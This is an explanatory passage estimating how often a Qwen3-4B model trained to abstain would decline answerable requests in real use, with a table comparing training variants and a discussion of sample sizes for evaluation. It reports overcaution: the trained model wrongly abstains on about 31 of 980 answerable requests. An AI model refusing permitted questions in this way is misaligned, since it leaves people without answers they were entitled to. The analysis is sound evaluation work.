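A model can do well on a balanced test and still abstain mistakenly most of the time in real use, because most real requests have answers. For example, assume that 2% of 1,000 requests are unanswerable. This figure is only an assumption, and the real share will differ between products. If a model has the 86.1% recall and 3.2% false-abstention rate of Qwen3-4B after payphone training, we would expect

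20 × 0.861 ≈ 17 correct abstentions

980 × 0.032 ≈ 31 mistaken abstentions

Only 17 of the 48 abstentions, or about 35%, were warranted. On Li and Gu's own test, where more than half of the questions were unanswerable, 97% of the same model's abstentions were warranted.

The table applies the same calculation to the other versions of the model.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct abstentions | Unanswerable requests missed | Mistaken abstentions | Share of abstentions warranted |
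|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 11 | 0 | 100% |
| Original, with the instruction | 15 | 5 | 6 | 72% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 15 | 5 | 9 | 63% |
| Trained on 672 unanswerable problems | 17 | 3 | 12 | 59% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 17 | 3 | 31 | 35% |

Compared with the written instruction, payphone training makes the model catch about two more unanswerable requests per thousand but also wrongly decline about 25 more answerable ones. That is worthwhile only if missing an unanswerable request does more than 11 times as much harm as declining an answerable one. This could easily be true for drug doses, but probably not for trivia. The model with the highest recall on the test is therefore not always the best one to use.

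These estimates are rough because the 3.2% comes from just 11 mistakes on 340 answerable questions. The true rate could plausibly be from 1.6% to 5.7%, which would put the share of warranted abstentions between about 52% and 24%. The original model made no mistakes on the 340 questions, but a model with a false-abstention rate of nearly 1% could do the same by luck. The test may also be harder than ordinary use, since many of its answerable questions are close copies of unanswerable ones.

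For 90% of abstentions to be warranted under the same assumptions, the model would have to wrongly abstain on less than about 0.2% of answerable requests. Showing this with reasonable confidence would take around 1,500 answerable requests with no mistaken abstentions. A random sample of real requests is ideal for this because it includes ordinary questions that researchers might not think to test.

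The same sample would measure recall poorly. A thousand requests would contain only about 20 unanswerable ones, enough to estimate recall to within roughly 15 percentage points, and some kinds of ignorance would probably not appear. The company would have to write more unanswerable requests itself, and those would cover only the kinds of ignorance it had thought of.
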